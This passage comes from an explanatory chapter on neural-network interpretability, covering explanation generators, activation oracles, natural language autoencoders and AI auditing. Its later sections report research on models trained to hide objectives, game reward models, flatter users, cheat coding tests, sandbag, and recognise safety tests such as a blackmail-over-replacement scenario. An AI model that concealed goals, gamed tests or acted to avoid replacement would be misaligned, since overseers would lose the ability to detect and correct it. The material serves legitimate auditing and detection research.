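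The evidence from large language models is newer. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without concept layers over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These results contradict the idea that the penalty for readability must grow as models improve. But the interpretability measures mostly concern how well the model predicts its concepts, separates them and relies on them. The bird models also predicted their concepts well and relied on them, so the harder test for Steerling-8B is whether a concept's score still tracks what its name describes when the usual clues are missing.

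## Training a model to write the explanation

A concept layer can only use the concepts on its list, and a person still has to interpret the scores. Training a second network to write explanations in sentences, the fourth approach in DARPA's call, avoids both problems. Early systems wrote captions justifying an image classifier's label. The newest ones turn a language model's activations into paragraphs of English. Nobody has correct explanations of a network's reasoning to train these systems on, so each method rewards something else, which limits how far users can trust the explanations.

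### Reasons for a bird's species

A few months before DARPA's call, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to explain why a photographed bird belonged to its species. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five written descriptions per photograph. The people who wrote them described only what the bird looked like, not how to identify it.

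The explainer receives the species that an image classifier predicted and a list of 8,192 numbers from the classifier's next-to-last layer. The classifier names the right species 84% of the time. The explainer writes a sentence one word at a time, and the system puts the species label in front of it. For one photograph, it explained the label "Kentucky warbler" by mentioning a black cheek patch and a black crown.

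Training has two goals. The relevance loss makes the sentences resemble what people wrote about the same photograph:

L_R = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next word | words so far, image, species)

The sum covers every word in a batch of N sentences. If the explainer gives a probability of 0.5 to the word a person used next, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

With this loss alone, the explainer could settle for sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species. The discriminative loss therefore rewards sentences that identify the species. A separate network reads the sentence without seeing the photograph and guesses the species, and the reward is the probability it gives to the right one, C. Training minimises

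L_R − λ × (average of p(C | sentence) over the explainer's own sentences)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. As with the choice of a module layout, gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so Hendricks and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The explainer writes a sentence, receives its reward, and becomes more likely to write that sentence again in proportion to the reward. Suppose "a black bird with a red eye" leads the second network to give "bronzed cowbird" a probability of 0.6, while "a black bird with a short bill" leads it to give 0.1. The first sentence then gets a push six times as strong.

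Hendricks and colleagues compared the full explainer with four simpler versions:

| Inputs | Reward for identifying the species | Match with people's descriptions (higher is better) | Average rank of the right species out of 200 | Bird-watchers' average ranking (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| species only | no | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| image only | no | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| both | no | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
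| image only | yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| both | yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The fourth column measures how distinctive the sentences are by ranking all 200 species on how well their descriptions match each sentence. The full explainer did best on every measure, but its lead with the bird-watchers was small. Only two bird-watchers took part, ranking sentences for 91 photographs, and a random order would give every version an average rank of 3. The version that never saw the photograph, and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, came second in their ranking. So even experienced bird-watchers may rate an explanation highly when it doesn't depend on the picture.

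### Justification and introspection

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how a network reached its output, from justifications, which argue that the output fits the evidence. If the output is "western grebe", an introspective explanation might be that a certain filter had a high activation, and a justification would be that the bird has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because people who know little about computer vision might find them more useful.

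The explainer reads the classifier's internals but gets no information about how the classifier weighed them. If the classifier recognised grebes mainly by the water around them, training would still reward the explainer for a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that mentions a red eye.

The explainer can also generate a justification for a wrong label. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", its justification included colours that weren't in the photograph. Such justifications are most dangerous when the classifier is wrong, because they give the user a fluent argument for the mistake.

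*Multimodal Explanations* (Park et al., 2018) added a highlighted region of the picture to the sentence. The system answers a question about a picture, uses the question, picture and answer to produce a map highlighting the evidence, and then writes a sentence based on the highlighted region. A user can check whether the region contains what the sentence mentions. Training on explanations written by people improved both the highlighting and the sentences. But the system makes the map after choosing its answer, so the map shows what the sentence is about, and the answer may have depended on something else.

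### Sentences about things that aren't in the picture

One objection to this approach is that the explainer is also a neural network, so users can't see why it chose its words any more than they can see why the classifier chose a label. For example, the explainer could learn what a species usually looks like and mention those features whether or not they are visible. The concept bottleneck models for birds seem to have had the same problem.

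Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) responded to this danger in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, which followed a short version, *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017). Their method checks sentences against the picture before showing one to the user:

1. The explainer writes many candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. The system splits each sentence into phrases, such as "red eye" and "black beak".
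3. A network that has learned to find described objects looks for each phrase in the photograph, and returns a region and a score.
4. Another network, the phrase critic, combines these into one score for the whole sentence, and the system uses this score to choose a sentence.

To train the critic, the researchers made false copies of sentences by changing one attribute, for example "yellow belly" to "red belly". The critic learned to score the original above the copy.

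This deals with half of the objection. The critic can reject a sentence about a red eye when the bird doesn't have one, but not when the red eye is visible and the classifier ignored it. The justifications describe the image more accurately, but they still don't report how the classifier made its decision. The checking also adds two more networks that users have to trust.

### Asking questions about activations

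Language models made it possible to use a copy of a network to explain the network itself. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025, building on earlier work. Researchers replace a word in the oracle's input with an activation from the target model, then ask a question such as "What language is this text in?"

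The training questions are ones researchers can already answer. For example, they instruct the target to bring up quantum mechanics, take an activation before it does, and train the oracle to say what the target will talk about. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that oracles have also recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations. This is the best evidence for the approach, since nobody could have learned those secrets by reading the conversations.

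Oracles can be unreliable, though. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 with a fairly simple recipe. Rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% either way. When the researchers asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unfounded theory about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict which of two answers a model was about to give, scoring 0.55 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also made up answers to arithmetic problems.

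A question hints at what a sensible answer would look like. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a believable answer without getting it from the activation. Researchers also have to think of the question first.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares it to a sparse autoencoder in which ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary of features. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method.

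The method uses three copies of a language model. The target stays unchanged. The verbaliser learns to turn the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn the text back into activations. For one activation, the process is:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers copy its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model. They rescale it to a length of 1.
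2. The verbaliser receives a fixed instruction with the activation inserted in place of one word. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces its guess, ĥ.
4. The error is the squared distance between them, |h − ĥ|².

The verbaliser is not given the original text. The reconstructor is not given the activation, so anything it gets right about that particular activation has to come from the paragraphs.

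Plain copies of the target can't do this at first, because a verbaliser writes nonsense when it first receives a deep activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 many passages of text and ask it to infer which features a language model represents at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the target represents.

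After the warm start, both parts train to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser chooses words, so it needs reinforcement learning, as the bird explainer did. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier way of writing. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

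The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Take a tiny case with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.08, so

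FVE = 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained verbaliser generates about 500 tokens per activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

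### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated one of the examples from that work on Claude Opus 4.6. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the model hadn't yet started the second line.

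To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the description and used it to change the model's activation:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They subtracted the original from the edited one, which gave a direction, Δ, pointing from the rabbit version to the mouse version.
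4. They added this direction to the target's activation at the line break and let the target write the second line.

The addition follows the formula

h_new = h + α × |h| × Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation's own length. With α at 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the steering succeeded only about half the time. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and some were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located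 the planning. It may have failed on the newer model because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer, or because the reconstruction is too rough.

The experiment shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change that shifts the rhyme as intended. It's weaker evidence that the model plans the rhyme, because the edit contains the word "mouse" and might simply make the model more likely to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this and ran another experiment that avoids the problem. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting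 difference. It gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit changed no other words, so it couldn't have worked just by promoting the word for the answer.

This is a better test, though the setting is fragile. Small details of the prompt changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the behaviour doesn't seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

A successful steering test also supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The rabbit description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which resembled nothing in the prompt and which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of invented content.

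### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the sentences true

The training rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can decode, and a false description can be just as easy to decode as a true one. Suppose a target's texts are all about either cats or dogs. If the verbaliser writes "about dogs" for every cat text and "about cats" for every dog text, the reconstructor can learn to swap them back. Reconstruction would then be perfect even though every description was false. The warm start makes a complete reversal unlikely, but the training does not directly correct a false detail that the verbaliser and reconstructor both use consistently.

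The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model split them into separate claims about the original text and check each one. It found claims about the general theme to be true much more often than claims about specifics. One description of a text about Korean historical records identified the subject correctly but included the name *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean name for a set of royal annals, which didn't appear in the text. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

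True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were too noisy to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

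These checks are seriously limited because they cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. The more interesting claims are about what the model is thinking, and there is nothing equivalent to check them against. If a verbaliser makes up quotations from the text, its claims about the model's thinking may also be made up.

There is still evidence that training adds real information to the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests where they knew what an activation should contain, and the descriptions did better on them as training went on. Some gains were small, such as the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improving from 83% to 86% on a classification test. They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in the wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French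 reduced the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the text. A description can still be false in its ordinary meaning, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

### An NLA that learned from false summaries

Independent researchers have since tested this weakness directly. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. For one of them, they asked Claude to write warm-start summaries that were related to each text but completely false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the finished descriptions:

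| NLA | FVE | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |

The important comparison is between the NLAs in the first two rows, which differed tenfold in how often their claims were true but hardly at all in reconstruction. Reinforcement learning raised the false NLA's rate of true claims slightly, from 0.08% to 0.7%, and lowered the normal one's from 21% to 7.6%. The last row isn't directly comparable because it comes from Anthropic's evaluation, which used a different judge and different texts. But it suggests that larger models may produce much better descriptions, and that a higher FVE isn't a sign of truer ones.

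False descriptions may work so well partly because they still get some details right. Zhang and Turner found that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the falsehoods vary systematically with the text, so the reconstructor can learn to decode them.

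Another of their experiments had a more favourable result. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space but gave no information about the activation. Training evidently removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it may keep false statements that do help.

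*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post by one researcher, found the same thing with a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. A judge found no support in the text for about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions. Yet the reconstructor was relying on these false details. Replacing the specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The post also cites a test in which a language model that saw the text but not the activation wrote descriptions that worked about as well for reconstruction, at least when it had several attempts.

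### Telling a true description from a nearly true one

Someone who uses an NLA to oversee a model needs to know whether a particular claim is true, while the reconstructor's task is to match a description to its activation. Denamganaï tested the two tasks separately on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a reader to turn each candidate description into an activation, then measuring how close that activation was to the real one.

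The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 35 conversations gave usable results, so this difference could be due to chance. Altering a claim increased the reconstructor's error by about 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

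Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true, which seems doubtful given how few claims Zhang and Turner's judge accepted for an NLA of the same model. If a description was already wrong about trademarks, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour it over one that was wrong about copyright. The 60.2% may therefore partly reflect errors in the descriptions, and not only a failure to tell true from false. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who has to rely on single claims. Denamganaï proposes adding rival descriptions to the training, so that the NLA has to rule out false descriptions as well as rebuild the activation.

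### Rewarding true claims

The simplest remedy is to reward true claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a score for the fraction of names and numbers in a description that appeared in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. So the false details weren't necessary for reconstruction at that level. But the score only counts exact matches, so a description could score high by copying names from the text while misstating what happened.

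Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as the judge instead. Anthropic supported this work, and Mossing helped develop the original method. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For instance, the description of a notice about a Korean language programme came to describe an academic event with some "institutional recognition element". Rewarding true claims only in the last 50 steps avoided most of this vagueness and still made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

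Neither reward applies to claims about the model's thinking. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge to ignore any claim it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. Making claims about the text more accurate might also improve claims about the model's thinking, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Information that isn't in the text

If a description only summarises the text, a reader could get the same information from the text. Denamganaï argues that a tool that reads activations can add something only on questions a reader can't answer from the text, and reports earlier evidence that released NLAs work largely as summarisers. The most useful tests are therefore about information that isn't evident from the text.

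Some of these results are encouraging. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. Further training on such differences helped with secret-keeping models left out of that training. The researchers are a university group with no stake in the method, and they knew the secret words in advance.

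Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal information that a model's activations reflect but that the model can't report well when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it to identify the writer's age group, native language or historical period. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Some of the advantage may come from the verbaliser's training, since its warm-start summaries came from a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, so a stronger model could get the information from the text itself.

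In the first 100 steps of training, the descriptions improved on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked. After that, they got worse at identifying the historical period of a text and the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. If a useful fact contributes little to rebuilding the activation, training can replace it with something that contributes more.

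The descriptions have also been weakest on questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong answer, and tested whether descriptions could show when the mark had caused the mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite a related study in which NLAs did not help predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

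## Inspecting the network compared with describing its outputs

Anyone who can run a model can ask it questions, change the prompt and see how the answer changes, or fit a simpler model that approximates its outputs, as LIME does. Inspecting the network requires more access and usually more work, so it is worth doing only if it reveals things that these methods miss.

| | Describing outputs | Inspecting the network |
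|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the ability to run the model | weights and activations, and often gradients |
| Use on another model | the same tests usually work unchanged | probes and autoencoders usually need new training |
| Cost | low per query, but a rare failure can take millions of queries to find | very low for a linear probe, very high for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) |
| What an auditor can check | what the model does on the inputs tried | what information the model holds on those inputs, and whether changing it changes the answer |
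| Typical failure | no test triggers the behaviour, or the model behaves differently in tests | the tool gives a wrong or vague description, or nobody sees why a correct one matters |

Both approaches can miss a behaviour if the auditor never tries the kind of prompt that triggers it. Most methods for inspecting the network have this limitation because they read activations, which exist only for inputs that someone has run.

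### How much access an auditor needs

An audit checks whether a system meets a standard, such as a law or its developer's own claims. As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access, where auditors send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also have white-box access, which adds the weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

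Their main reason is that nobody can try every input. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it misbehave. However many inputs the auditor tries without seeing a failure, they cannot rule one out without assuming something about the untried inputs.

Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks harmful answers, for example, auditors can't tell how the model behaves without it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. When auditors find a problem, the outputs give them little idea how to fix it.

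With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to find inputs that cause failures much more efficiently than by guessing. They can train the model briefly on new examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. They can also use probes and other interpretability tools. Only these tools have much to do with explanation, since gradient searches and further training mainly produce examples of bad behaviour without explaining why it happened. A regulator could therefore support white-box access while doubting that interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders are useful.

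Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability tools with an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can at best collect answers that don't seem to pander. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because a model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent.

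This is right in principle, but the test will rarely give that result. A capable model almost certainly represents what a user has just told it, so the classifier will succeed whether or not the information affects the answer, as a probe for the larger input does on network A. A failure isn't conclusive either, because the model may store the information in a form the classifier can't read.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It doesn't reveal the developer's trade secrets, it costs less, and the same audit still works after the developer changes how the system is built. It also gives firmer evidence, because outputs definitely come from the system and their meaning is harder to dispute than that of other evidence.

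For some audits, outputs are the right evidence. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of employers' automated hiring tools, which tests whether a tool's decisions affect some groups of people worse than others. Auditors can measure this directly from the decisions. Finding a feature for gender inside the tool would not be enough to show bias, since the tool might hardly use that feature.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, including whether developers followed good practice, and that auditors will often need more access. Casper and colleagues say that deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. They disagree in practice mostly about scale. Cen and Alur think that auditors can't tailor a procedure to every system, so they often won't need full access. Casper and colleagues think that the gain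 in scrutiny is worth the trouble, and that developers can protect their secrets by letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or by hosting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Neither paper measures how often inspection finds something that questioning misses. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

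Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model on invented research about the faults of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to this research, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Its underlying objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where their preferences were faulty.

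Four teams looked for this objective without knowing what it was. All three teams that could inspect the model and search its training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The training data may have helped the successful teams more than inspecting the network did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the training data.

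Later work with AI agents as auditors supports the same conclusion. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented research. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Questioning alone can also be effective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

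In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game but withheld the training data. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that didn't include the invented research. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. To win, it had to find the model's odd habits and establish in its report that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented faults in reward models.

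According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the model's turn, labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

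This is the best direct evidence that inspection can reveal something questioning doesn't. But the agents with NLAs still lost at least 85% of their games, and several details of the design helped them:

- The target was something the model knew, which suits a tool that reads what a model represents. NLAs didn't significantly help agents find more of the odd habits.
- The layer mattered. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never reward models.
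- The researchers extended an earlier grading scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought it undervalued. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports that they had graded by hand.

The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights contained the invented research. An activation may have prompted it to produce the research from those weights, even if the activation didn't contain that information. This might not matter to an auditor, since the clue was correct and any real auditor could copy the model too. But the description would then be a less faithful account of the activation.

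The NLA did not help agents that could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, because they searched for "reward model" and found the invented research almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the problem to be in that data and mostly searched the wrong documents. The NLA did raise these agents' success rate.

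### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on one flawed model can't show which of them work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained every model to keep its behaviour secret, using a weaker or a stronger method.

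Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without the secrecy training, models trained on documents disclosed the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger secrecy training method reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 set-ups.

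With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools all worked from outside, by having the model write something other than a normal answer:

- continuing a piece of raw text, outside any conversation (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%)
- continuing an answer whose first words the auditor has written (51.6%)

In each case, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three tools did no better than chat.

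The tools that used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, did worse. On models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained on conversations with that method, they changed it by less than a point. With the stronger method, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

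On this benchmark, questioning clearly beat inspection. However, the best tool owed much of its lead to how the researchers had made the models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, and this tool succeeded up to 87% of the time on such models. Real models may not have been trained on documents that describe their flaws. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

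The inputs also differed. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could suggest what the generated prompts should cover. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Generic prompts are unlikely to activate that behaviour, and none of the internal tools helped find it. When these models wrote the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

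Sometimes the internal tools found the right clue but the agent failed to use it. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features, for the format of programming-contest problems, but agents kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and found it with outside tools too. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might make better use of the same readings.

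Both approaches worked well on one behaviour, in which some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On the easier models trained on documents, chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, an activation oracle to 14, and the generated prompts to 15.

The benchmark could also overstate how well inspection works. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this sort changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. They also cite a game where querying the models wasn't enough because they were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. A deliberate failure can look just like a real one when judged only by a model's outputs.

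### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in normal use. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it uses blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not use blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

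Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the NLA describe the activations, and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a sign of test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of the evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts as test-aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test. Anthropic reports test-awareness rates of 26% for a popular set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for real conversations.

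Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when it should. They strengthened and weakened a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, and the measurement rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the changes were small enough to be noise.

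These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages mean little by themselves. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a 1% false-positive rate per description would make 39% of transcripts look test-aware if the errors were independent. The low figure for real conversations rules out an error rate that high on ordinary text, but not necessarily on text that resembles a test. The method can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the passage expressing that awareness.

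Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that an NLA is the only way to detect this. An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might not answer honestly.

Once researchers find the direction for being tested, they can also use it to make a test more informative. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests, partly because it was very good at recognising them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while the tests ran. This seemed to stop the model treating the tests as tests. The method didn't require an autoencoder or an explanation of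 how the model recognised tests.

Outputs can also show whether test awareness makes test results misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often "metagame", or reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from metagaming. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. Reading activations could suggest that a model suspects a test, but only comparing its behaviour in tests and real use could show which way the suspicion changed that behaviour.

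### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself an output, although it reads like a description of the model's internal computation. The model's training may not require the reasoning to include everything that affected the answer.

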